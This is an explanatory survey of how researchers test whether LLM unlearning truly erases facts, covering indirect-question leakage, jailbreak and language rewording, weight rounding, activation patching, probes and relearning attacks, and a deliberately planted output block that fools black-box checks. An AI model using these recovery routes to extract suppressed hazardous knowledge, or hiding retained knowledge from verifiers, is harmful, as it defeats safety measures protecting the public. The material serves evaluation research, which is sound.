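| Method | Questions used in unlearning | Direct | Direct or unnamed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | Direct | 0% | 12% | 8% |
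| Gradient difference | Direct and reversed | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| NPO | Direct | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| NPO | Direct and reversed | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| RMU | Direct | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| RMU | Direct and reversed | 8% | 68% | 96% |

After RMU with direct questions, the model revealed one of the 25 facts when the question named Challenger, and 20 once the researchers added questions that did not name it. One would expect this result from a topic-triggered block. The trigger seemed to be the capitalised word "Challenger", since the RMU model reacted to it wherever it appeared, including in unrelated questions, but did not react to "challenger" in lower case.

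The reversed questions are weaker evidence that the details survived. They all point to the same event, and only two space shuttles were ever lost in flight, so a model that had forgotten every detail could still name Challenger in at least one of 15 attempts.

Adding reversed questions to the unlearning data cut NPO's leakage on them from 92% to 0%. This drop doesn't show erasure either, because a kind of question used in training is no longer an independent test. Neither training set included the questions without the topic's name.

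Once a test covers several routes, rewording the questions further may reveal little more. In a larger experiment with four topics, Peleg and colleagues tried French, Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks, and the share of revealed facts rose by at most two percentage points. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports similar stability for its own method. On WMDP-cyber, the unlearned model scored 27.2% in English, no higher in three other languages, and at most 29.5% with jailbreaks. However, this test scores the letter the model picks, and ranking the answer texts by probability can reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in the letter choices.

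### Six kinds of multi-step question

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark from six forms of logical inference. They used facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and had GPT-4o write questions that depend on a forgotten fact without stating it:

- **Chain:** on which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? The model has to get from Louis Joseph to France, then from France to Europe.
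- **Rule applied to a case:** what is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker?
- **Alias:** the question uses another name for the subject.
- **Shared property:** what do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls.)
- **Elimination:** the question rules out one candidate, which leaves the answer.
- **Backward inference:** if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X won't, what follows about X?

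The effects of six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B depended heavily on the form of the question. Task-vector unlearning, for example, cut Llama's accuracy by 63.5% on chain questions but by only 27.6% on backward inference.

Qian and colleagues then tried to bring the lost answers back in three ways: by sampling several replies, by rounding the weights to lower precision, and by altering the prompt. Their measure was

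recovery rate = forgotten questions answered correctly after the attempt / all forgotten questions

The rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 38 of 45 comparisons across five methods: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors and PALU, which flattens the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The average difference was about five percentage points. The sixth method, which changes the model's attention, mostly showed the opposite. Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves the deeper relations between facts largely intact.

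Part of the difference may come from guessing. In the sampling test, one correct reply out of five is enough. If a model has lost a fact and guesses correctly with probability g on each try, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − g)⁵

A 2% chance of guessing correctly on each try gives a recovery rate of about 10% over five tries, and a 10% chance gives 41%. A continent is easier to guess than a country, so multi-step questions could have a higher recovery rate even if no facts had survived unlearning.

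Some questions can also be answered by logic alone. In the backward-inference example, the premises already imply that X is not a student of Dumbledore. After unlearning with the attention-based method, Llama's accuracy rose by 44% on backward inference and by 55% on questions that apply a rule. Unlearning cannot have taught Llama the forgotten facts, so these scores must partly measure something other than knowledge of them.

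The rounding test gives better evidence for claim A, that the facts survive. If unlearning changes a weight by less than the rounding step, rounding often gives that weight the same value it would have in a rounded copy of the original model. Rounding adds no information about the facts, yet it recovered 85.7% of the direct questions and 88.5% of the multi-step ones in Llama after gradient ascent. For claim A, the high rate for both kinds matters more than the small difference between them.

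### ShadowBench

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) replaced people's names with descriptions. Each question gives one fact about an unnamed person, such as founding the Boring Company, and the model has to choose another fact about the same person from four options. To answer, it usually has to identify the person.

In the main experiment, Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to forget Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers that named him. They tested only questions the original models had answered correctly, so both started at 100%. They also measured how often the models named Musk in their written reasoning and how well they answered similar questions about people the models were supposed to remember. The last column gives the models' perplexity on general material. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and a perplexity of 5 is like choosing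 among five equally likely tokens.

| Model and method | Correct on Musk | Reasoning names Musk | Correct on other people | General perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
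| Llama, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

Qwen lost much of its direct recall. NPO, for example, raised its perplexity on the correct direct answers from 2.5 to 2,531. Yet Qwen still chose the correct answer to most of the questions that didn't name Musk, and it named him in its reasoning about 90% of the time. Guessing could explain some of the correct choices, but a model is very unlikely to write the right name so often by chance, so the link from the Boring Company to Musk evidently survived.

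Llama's seemingly more thorough forgetting of Musk came with a general collapse. Maharjan and Liu recognised the collapse because Llama's accuracy on questions about other people fell to between 36.5% and 52%, and its general perplexity rose to between 27 and 82. The drop in accuracy is the clearer sign, because Qwen's perplexity after NPO was higher than Llama's after gradient difference. After NPO, Llama did about equally badly on Musk and on people it was meant to remember, so there is little sign that it forgot Musk selectively.

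Qwen was also damaged. NPO raised its perplexity from 3.2 to 466 on direct answers it was meant to keep, so the models differ only in the degree of damage.

Maharjan and Liu also asked Qwen to redo 50 questions it had answered correctly, but without naming the person in its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. They conclude that the model uses the name to get from one fact to the other, although the unusual instruction may itself have disrupted the reasoning.

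When Maharjan and Liu extended the NPO test to other people, the two measures sometimes diverged. For a well-known actor, Qwen named him in its reasoning in 76.7% of cases but chose the right fact in only 36.6%. For three obscure people, it never gave the name, yet its accuracy was between 60% and 90%. They attribute this to direct links between the facts, though clues in the wording of the options could have the same effect.

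### Recoverable facts and general damage

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split across six unlearning methods, three models and three datasets. Either much of the forgotten knowledge could be recovered without changing the weights, or the model had lost much else as well. Average recovery was 51.2% for recent news, 30.7% for the Harry Potter books and 54.4% for hazardous biology. The biology figure is hard to interpret because the questions were multiple-choice and the researchers could try each one several times.

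Researchers tracked two measures during training, the recovery rate and the share of replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. One version of NPO began with high recovery and ended with heavy damage. RMU caused less collapse, but its recovery rate stayed high. A collapsed model's output no longer depended on any part of the question. Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to losses that penalise every word in the text to be forgotten, including common words such as "when" and "get".

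A low recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of damage, because little can be recovered from a model that produces nonsense. In Qian and colleagues' benchmark, PALU kept recovery below 13% on Llama but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

Standard benchmarks can miss harmless knowledge that unlearning has destroyed. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated test cases to look for these losses. In up to 98.7% of the cases, the unlearned model gave an irrelevant or nonsensical reply to something the original model could answer. Because the procedure searched for gaps, this is not the failure rate on ordinary questions. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) also describes how a model can appear to have forgotten something on standard tests when that knowledge can still be recovered.

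### The need for a reference score

A model may answer an indirect question correctly even after a fact has been erased, by guessing, by working the answer out from facts it was meant to keep, or by finding it in the question. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put so much new information into a model that they may reteach it the answer.

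A wrong answer doesn't prove erasure either, because indirect questions are harder even for models that have not undergone unlearning. On facts about obscure actors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 56.9% when Maharjan and Liu removed the names. In Qian and colleagues' study, the original models correctly answered 82% to 85% of the direct questions but only 61% to 66% of the multi-step ones.

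A reference model would show how many answers are available without the facts. A rough estimate of what survived is then

surviving share = (unlearned score − reference score) / (original score − reference score)

Qwen scored about 65% on the Musk questions after NPO, down from 100%. If a model that knew nothing about Musk would score 25%, the estimated share of Qwen's Musk knowledge that survived is 53%. If clues in the questions would raise that model's score to 50%, the estimate falls to 30%. General damage to the unlearned model would make both estimates too low.

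Researchers can compare an unlearned model with a reference model on TOFU. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports how often forgotten answers appear when a model answers the same question many times, and one version of its method matched the reference model. No ready-made reference model exists for facts about Musk or the Challenger disaster. Maharjan and Liu, Peleg and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues compared their unlearned models only with the originals, so their scores on indirect questions don't give a reliable estimate of the share of facts that survived.

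## How can the inside of an unlearned model be tested?

An unlearned model that answers a question wrongly may still store the fact. Researchers who have the model's weights can investigate further by examining the internal states it computes for the question, or by retraining it briefly and checking whether lost facts return. Both tests need a baseline model that never learned the facts, because such a model also has internal states and can learn from retraining.

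### The depth score, step by step

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* proposes a score from 0, for a fact that the unlearned model still represents in full, to 1, for a fact as absent as it is from a reference model. The method copies internal states into the original model and checks how well it can still produce the answer. For each fact, the steps are:

1. The original model processes the question together with the correct answer, and the experimenter records the log-probability of the answer tokens. Only the tokens that carry the fact count, such as "Seoul, South Korea" after "Ji-Yeon Park was born in".
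2. At one layer, the experimenter replaces the original model's residual stream with the reference model's, at the positions that predict those tokens. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter records the average loss in log-probability. This is repeated for every layer.
3. The experimenter does the same with the unlearned model's states, which gives a second loss for each layer.
4. Layers where the reference model's states cost 0.05 or less drop out, because such small losses are probably noise.
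5. At each remaining layer, the experimenter divides the second loss by the first and clips the ratio to between 0 and 1.
6. The score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the first loss.

In symbols, with R for the loss from the reference model's states at a layer and U for the loss from the unlearned model's states:

score = sum over layers of R × clip(U/R, 0, 1) / sum over layers of R

Here is a made-up example with two layers:

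| Layer | Loss with reference states (R) | Loss with unlearned states (U) | Ratio | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Later | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The score is (0.5 + 0.9) / (2.0 + 1.0), or about 0.47. An unweighted average of the ratios would be 0.58, but the earlier layer counts double because R, the drop caused by the reference model's states, is twice as large there. When no ratio needs clipping, the weights cancel and the score is total U divided by total R.

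These patches go in the opposite direction from Hong and colleagues', which copied states from the original model into the unlearned one. The original model now receives the patch, and because it still contains the fact, it might supply the answer itself. After an early patch, for example, later attention layers can still collect information from the subject's tokens, which the patch did not change. Patching in the reference model's states shows how much the original model can rebuild in this way. For one TOFU question about an author's genre, this caused a drop of only 0.05 at layer 7, but 0.84 at layer 11 and 1.71 at the last layer. The late layers therefore influence the score most.

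The researchers acknowledge that clipping can give a badly damaged model the same score as one that has lost only the fact. If unlearning has scrambled the model's internal states, U can be far larger than R, but the clipped ratio is still 1. The score therefore needs a separate check of general ability.

### Validation and ranking of methods

To validate the score, the researchers applied it to models trained on known shares of the forget set. Across three sizes of Llama, models trained without half of the set scored 0.46 to 0.50, and models trained without a tenth of it scored 0.10 to 0.15.

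They also compared 30 models trained on data that included the forget set with 30 trained without it. In 97.1% of all possible pairs with one model from each group, the model trained without the facts had the higher score. The best measure based on outputs ranked 94.7% of pairs correctly. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups, and the researchers suggest it as a threshold for calling a model erased.

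They then scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows one version for each of the eight methods, chosen for its results on other measures. The membership score measures how closely the unlearned model matches the reference model when an attacker uses output probabilities to guess which texts were in each model's training data.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score | Membership score |
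|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match its old predictions with the true answer suppressed | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the true answer | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| DPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | Match a random vector internally | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | Avoid the true answer | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | Avoid the true answer and keep the retain set | 0.515 | 0.789 |
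| Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | Answer "I don't know" | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed the threshold. NPO does better than SimNPO on membership but worse on depth, and adding the depth score to the overall ranking reverses their order. When the researchers included depth in choosing NPO's settings, they selected a higher learning rate, and NPO's depth score rose by 0.199.

An average can hide large differences between types of question. In one model fine-tuned on refusals, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 on average, while every other type scored below 0.05. The researchers suggest this is because "I don't know" partly contradicts "yes" but has no particular relation to a name or a book title. All these results come from TOFU, so they do not show how well the score works for facts learned in pre-training.

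### The information-decomposition audit

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) instead tests whether a model's internal states reveal that a text belonged to the forget set. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those states. After unlearning with each of the main methods tested, a probe could still distinguish forget-set texts from others.

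To find out how much of this information was already in the original model, they split it into parts. Let Y be the label "in the forget set" or "not in the forget set", B the original model's state and U the unlearned model's state. Then

I(Y; B) = unlearned information + residual information

I(Y; U) = new information + residual information

Residual information is the information about Y that the states of both the original and unlearned models contain, and unlearned information is what only the original model's state contains. Goel and colleagues estimate residual information by training one probe on each model's last-layer states and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is a lower bound because a better pair of probes might find more, so a high value is evidence that information remains, but a low value does not show that it is gone.

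A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the residual was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. Across three model families, fine-tuning tended to reverse the unlearning more successfully when the residual was higher (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71). A standard membership test gave correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

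The exact figures should be read with some caution. The unlearned and residual parts should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every method, but the published totals for Llama range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU. It is also unclear what the probes detect in the original model, since that model is normally trained on both groups of TOFU authors together.

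A larger limitation for claim A, that the facts survive, is that evidence of membership does not show that a model retains specific facts. A model might react in a recognisable way to questions about an author without retaining the author's birthplace. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only membership and leave specific attributes to future work.

### A probe for memorised passages

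Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, test whether a model still carries a trace of a passage it once memorised. Pythia-70M, a small open model, can recite the start of the MIT software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy paired this text and several others with paraphrases that the model had not memorised. For instance, "Permission is hereby granted" became "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

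A probe could separate one such pair just by recognising the words. Rupa and Andy therefore trained it on all the pairs except one and tested it on the pair they had left out. They also measured how well a probe could distinguish two paraphrases when the model had memorised neither:

gap = accuracy on memorised text and paraphrase − accuracy on two paraphrases

At Pythia's last layer, the accuracies were 99.2% and 45.5%, a gap of 54 percentage points. Averaged over the layers, the gap was between 19 and 35 points in three models. Not all of this gap reflects memorisation, because a Pythia model with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything, had an average gap of 19 points on a slightly smaller set of texts, compared with 32 for the trained model. However, the random model's gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last.

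The probe's last-layer accuracy was 92.9% both before unlearning and after gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know". Rupa and Andy conclude that these methods leave the trace in place. But with seven texts and seven paraphrases, 92.9% is 13 correct out of 14. When they shuffled the labels, the best accuracy across five layers reached that level in about one trial in twenty.

In a smaller experiment with a better baseline, researchers trained a tiny transformer that had memorised nine invented secrets to imitate one that had never seen them. The probability of the secrets fell to 0.000026, but a probe still detected the memorised texts with 92.2% accuracy. In the model that had never seen the secrets, the best probe accuracy at any layer was 66.1%.

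Probe results can also be misleading when accuracy is very low. Rupa and Andy developed an unlearning method that reduces the difference between memorised and other text along the direction a probe uses. Afterwards, a new probe misclassified every held-out text at the last layer. An auditor could mistake this 0% accuracy for proof of erasure, although swapping the two labels would turn it into 100%. Rupa and Andy therefore report the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This also raises the average chance result, to about 66% with seven test cases, so the reported value still needs to be compared with results from shuffled labels.

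### Why a readable fact may go unused

A probe is a component that the experimenter adds to the model. It can show that a state contains some information, but the model's later layers may not use that information. Suppose a state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, that both indicate "Apple", and the model computes the score for "Apple" as 3x₁ + 0x₂. If unlearning sets x₁ to zero and leaves x₂ alone, a probe can still read the fact from x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the answer. This result would support claim A, but it would not show how the model retrieved the fact before unlearning.

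Rupa and Andy tested this distinction in the original Pythia-70M. At layer 4, they removed the direction w that the probe had learned to read:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where h is the state and w has length 1. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model continued to recite the memorised texts. Their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token, so on average each token kept at least 89% of its earlier probability. The model had hardly been using the direction that the probe read.

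A probe can also pick up clues unrelated to the forgotten fact, such as a name that suggests a nationality. Training the same kind of probe on a reference model shows how accurate the probe can be without the fact.

A simple reader may also make the opposite error and miss information that the model can use. The logit lens converts a middle layer's state directly into token scores, as though it were the last layer's. For a TOFU author who writes historical fiction, the genre's erasure score after DPO was 0.801 using the logit lens, but the depth score was only 0.209. Unlearning had changed the form of the states, but the original model's later layers could still turn them into the answer. Patching is therefore better than a probe for testing whether a surviving signal can affect the output.

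### Controls for a relearning test

Retraining a model on a fact teaches it that fact, whether or not it knew the fact before. A relearning test must therefore check facts that the retraining data doesn't state or imply, as Deeb and Roger's test did.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, usually retrained and tested models on the same forget set. In one series of runs, a version of NPO lowered the model's accuracy on that set only from 78.9% to 78.8%, and retraining then raised it to 83.8%. There was almost no lost accuracy to recover, so nearly all of this gain must have been new learning. The researchers suggest that unlearning may have prepared the model to learn the material better. Giving the original model the same retraining would test that idea.

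The reference model must also receive the same retraining, to show how much a model without the facts would gain from it. The recovery that needs explaining is

excess recovery = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the reference model

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned TOFU authors in Llama 3.2 1B, then retrained the models on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete on its own. If the model needs the first six of ten tokens to get the rest right, the extraction strength is 0.4.

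| Model | Before retraining | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

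The retain set contains none of the forgotten authors, and retraining on it did not improve the reference model, so the recovery in that column must come from knowledge left in the unlearned models. The last two columns do not separate retraining facts from test facts, but the reference model barely improved there either. Such brief retraining was evidently too weak to teach the answers from scratch, so most of RMU's rise to 0.742 also reflects knowledge that survived unlearning.

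The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered more when retrained on the retain set than on the forget set. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model, leaving its general ability score at 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the reference model. Retraining on the retain set raised that score to 0.598 and also restored some of the forgotten answers.

### Speed and final level of recovery

The speed of recovery matters most when the retraining data includes the tested facts. Any model can learn those facts with enough training, so the main sign that they survived unlearning is that the unlearned model learns them faster than the reference model does.

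*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* makes a comparison of this kind after one pass through the forget set:

agreement = 1 − |gain of unlearned model − gain of reference model| / (|gain of unlearned model| + |gain of reference model|)

If the unlearned model gains 0.30 and the reference model gains 0.10, the agreement is 0.5. For measures of how closely a reply matches the correct wording, the average agreement was at most 0.20, because the unlearned models regained the answers much faster than the reference model learned them. The depth score had an average agreement of 0.900. The researchers consider this stability a strength, but it could also be a weakness, since a score that stays high while the answers return does not detect their return.

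When the tested facts are absent from the retraining data, the final accuracy is stronger evidence, because the reference model should stay near its starting point however long retraining lasts. The speed of recovery then indicates how little effort an attacker would need. Recording accuracy throughout retraining also avoids stopping before a slow recovery has begun, or missing an early recovery because later damage to individual facts reversed it.

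Xu and colleagues found that, with equal amounts of data, retraining on the forget set restored performance faster than retraining on retain-set or unrelated texts. In their main experiments, as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it collapses performance on the retain set and whether retraining restores performance on the forget set. After a single unlearning request, most methods caused moderate forgetting that was easy to reverse. They then applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. The table shows its accuracy after gradient ascent at three learning rates, followed by retraining on the combined forget sets. The original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

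| Learning rate | Forget set, before and after retraining | Retain set, before and after retraining | Drift, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

The retain-set results are more informative than the forget-set results because retraining did not include the retain set. At the two lower learning rates, retain-set accuracy recovered almost completely, so most of that knowledge must have survived the collapse. Accuracy on both sets depended on something that unlearning disrupted and retraining repaired. This could be either a shared retrieval pathway or the model's general ability to predict text.

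At the highest learning rate, the model recovered almost nothing. Xu and colleagues call this loss irreversible, but they showed only that their limited retraining failed to reverse it. A heavily damaged model might need much more training to reveal any surviving facts.

Developers want permanent forgetting without collapse. Xu and colleagues did not see this in their main experiments, but came closer with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one run, unlearning cut accuracy on the forget set to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In another, unlearning cut it to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated texts raised it to 31.5%. However, these were the slower kinds of retraining, and unlearning had also cut retain-set accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points. They describe the forgetting as only "seemingly" irreversible.

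The drift column gives the average distance that the model's internal states moved, measured at each layer in the two directions along which the original states varied most. A very large drift before any retraining indicated that recovery would fail. But drift measures overall change and doesn't identify which facts remain. Xu and colleagues also use CKA, another measure of internal similarity. In the depth-score study, CKA correctly separated models that had learned the forget set from models that had not in only 64.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Such measures are better at detecting severe damage than at showing whether a particular fact survived.

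### Forget-retain alignment as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also looked for a way to predict recovery without retraining the model. Their predictor is based on which weights changed. Earlier work had used the distance between the original and unlearned weights, but random damage increases that distance too.

Take a weight Wᵢⱼ, which multiplies input j to a layer. Let fⱼ and rⱼ be the strength of that input on forget-set and retain-set texts. The weight's relative importance for each set is

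forget importance = |Wᵢⱼ| × fⱼ/rⱼ

retain importance = |Wᵢⱼ| × rⱼ/fⱼ

The predictor compares both with the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights:

alignment gap = cos(forget importance, squared changes) − cos(retain importance, squared changes)

A high value means that unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set. Such changes should be hard to reverse by retraining on the retain set, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and a weight whose input is close to zero on retain-set texts hardly moves. This argument is weaker when the attacker also has forget-set data.

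Even with retraining on both sets, the alignment gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery across 30 unlearned models, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for weight distance was −0.36. With the researchers' own pruning method excluded, the correlations were −0.74 for the alignment gap and −0.10 for weight distance.

The predictor is much less useful for comparing methods that change most weights a little. RMU had a higher average alignment gap than NPO in both Llama sizes, so it should have resisted retraining better. But its extraction strength rose by 0.64 and 0.70 after retraining on both sets, while NPO's rose by about 0.20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor mostly separates selective changes from diffuse ones.

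Their pruning method applies the same principle by setting weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. On WMDP-cyber, it reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 58.3% to 42.9%. Retraining on the retain set did not raise that accuracy, though as with RepSelect, this does not prove that the knowledge was erased. Pruning also lowered the general MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU cut WMDP accuracy to 47.9%, but the same retraining raised it to 55.2%, reversing 70% of the loss.

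### What a shared pathway does to each test

A disturbance in a shared pathway can make the depth score too high. Suppose the possible answers in the toy memory are the correct answers for its three facts and "I don't know". The original memory scores the right answer 3 and the others 0, while a reference memory scores all four 0. After the shared update, the right answer still scores 3, but "I don't know" scores 4.

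Copying the reference memory's output into the original lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25, and copying the unlearned memory's output lowers it by 1.20. The depth score is 1.20/1.25, or 0.96, although all three facts are intact. A high score shows that the unlearned model no longer forms an answer that the original can use, but the weights may still contain the fact. If the block acts only near the output, the earlier layers still have low ratios and the score is lower.

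A probe reacts differently. If a shared update adds the same vector b to every state, a linear probe with weights w and constant c computes

w · (h + b) + c = w · h + (c + w · b)

Only the constant changes, so a newly trained probe can read the fact as well as before, but one trained on the original model may fail. A membership probe can also give misleading results. If the shift b appears only on forget-set questions, the probe can distinguish them by the block itself, even if the facts are gone.

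As the toy memory showed, a relearning test detects surviving facts more easily when they are behind a shared block than when they are behind separate ones. If the retain set uses the blocked pathway, retraining on that set may be enough to recover the facts.

The two kinds of test can give conflicting results, as they do for RMU. Its depth score was slightly higher than NPO's, and it had the lowest residual information in Goel and colleagues' audit. Yet when Chen and colleagues retrained on both sets, RMU recovered the most in both sizes of Llama. After retraining on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten authors, it recovered the most only in the smaller model. In the larger one, its extraction strength rose by 0.07, compared with 0.21 for gradient ascent. The result in the smaller model is consistent with RMU disrupting a step that many facts share, but the result in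 the larger model supports that explanation much less. The studies also used different models and settings, so the comparison is only approximate. A high depth score followed by strong recovery of facts left out of the retraining generally points to a block before the answer forms, while a high score without recovery could mean either erasure or separate blocks.

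## What can a verifier conclude without a reference model?

For most deployed models, nobody can build a reference model, so a verifier needs some other way to estimate how the model would behave if it had never learned the facts.

### Substitutes for a reference model

One substitute for a reference model is a set of comparable facts that the tested model never saw. To check whether the model has lost the fact that Apple owns Beats Music, a verifier could also ask it about takeovers announced after its training data ends. If the model is no better at naming Apple than at naming the buyers in the later deals, the verifier has found no trace of the fact. The comparison is less reliable when the deals are poorly matched, because a famous buyer is easier to guess than an obscure one.

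Planting fictitious facts solves the matching problem. A developer could invent 200 facts, add a random half to the training data and later unlearn that half. Any remaining difference between the two halves must come from the training. Planting facts by fine-tuning takes little compute and also allows a reference model for those facts, as in TOFU. But Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests that unlearning may remove such facts more thoroughly than pre-trained ones, so the test may overstate how well unlearning works. Planting the facts in the pre-training data avoids this problem, but the developer has to do it before training the model.

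A verifier can also use the untouched base model. If the facts were learned in fine-tuning, the base model shows how probable each answer was without them. If they were learned in pre-training, the base model was trained on them too, so it can only show how hard the questions are and what full recovery would look like.

### The distribution-restoration study

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used all three substitutes and also built reference models to check them against. They tested nine open models of at most 1.7 billion weights, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, they taught the model four invented facts to forget later and four to keep, using several phrasings of each. They then repeated the training without the forget facts to get a reference model. Without the four facts to keep, a developer could pass the test by going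 back to the base model.

They then produced 820 unlearned models with several methods and settings. A common way to judge such models is to compare their predictions with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Models that looked adequate by this standard still retained the facts. On paraphrases not used in training or unlearning, their loss on the right answers averaged 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 2.82 nats makes an answer about 17 times as probable. This is further evidence for claim A, that the facts survive.

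Gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to match the base model's old predictions mostly suppressed the phrasings in their own loss. On new paraphrases, 77% to 87% of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the facts. Task-vector unlearning and a mask that sets selected MLP weights to zero, which both change the weights more directly, extended the forgetting to new phrasings but damaged the facts the model should have kept.

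Yang and Yeung describe this as a split between loss-based and weight-space methods, but the mask is also learned from a loss, with the same objective as the method that matches the base model's predictions. The two methods differ in how they can change the weights, so the objective alone does not determine whether forgetting extends beyond the trained phrasings.

### A screen based on never-learned facts

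To detect surviving knowledge without a reference model, Yang and Yeung compare the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same type that no model ever saw. For each fact, they calculate

change = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

The losses on forgotten and never-learned facts are both measured on paraphrases that were not used in training or unlearning. Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 nats on a forgotten fact and also on a never-learned one. After unlearning, the loss has dropped by 4 nats to 5 on the forgotten fact, but by only 0.5 to 8.5 on the never-learned one. The model therefore still predicts the forgotten fact much better than it did before training. General damage would tend to raise both losses, so comparing the two changes within the same model largely cancels it out.

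The screen rejects a model if the changes for its forgotten facts rank significantly below those for the never-learned facts. With four facts of each kind, the most extreme ranking occurs by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4%. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models per case, so they needed a chance below 0.05/20, or 0.25%. No model could have failed with so few facts, however much it retained. Raising the number of never-learned facts to 16 lowers the chance to 1 in 4,845, and the screen then rejected 498 of the 820 models. Adding never-learned facts takes almost no work, because nobody has to train a model on them.

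The researchers also tried the screen on models whose state they knew. It rejected the model that still had the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44. But acceptance means only that the screen found no significant trace. Of the 322 models that passed the main test, 28% were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, even allowing for the normal variation between reference models.

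### What questions alone cannot certify

A verifier who can only ask a model questions cannot rule out that its knowledge has been deliberately blocked. Yang and Yeung built such a block by taking the model that still knew the facts and subtracting 10 from the output scores of the tokens in the answers to be forgotten. The screen accepted this model in 28 of 45 cases, because a one-sided test does not penalise a model for appearing to know too little. Even with further checks on its answers, including a comparison with the reference model, it passed in 12 cases. All its knowledge was intact, and the researchers note that it would relearn the facts instantly.

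For some facts, the verifier also cannot find the right threshold. Suppose the retained documents imply a forgotten fact in one world but not in another, and the verifier's observations are the same in both. A reference model would answer correctly in the first world but not in the second, so no rule based on those observations can give the right verdict in both. Yang and Yeung prove a version of this under strong assumptions about how the adequate models differ.

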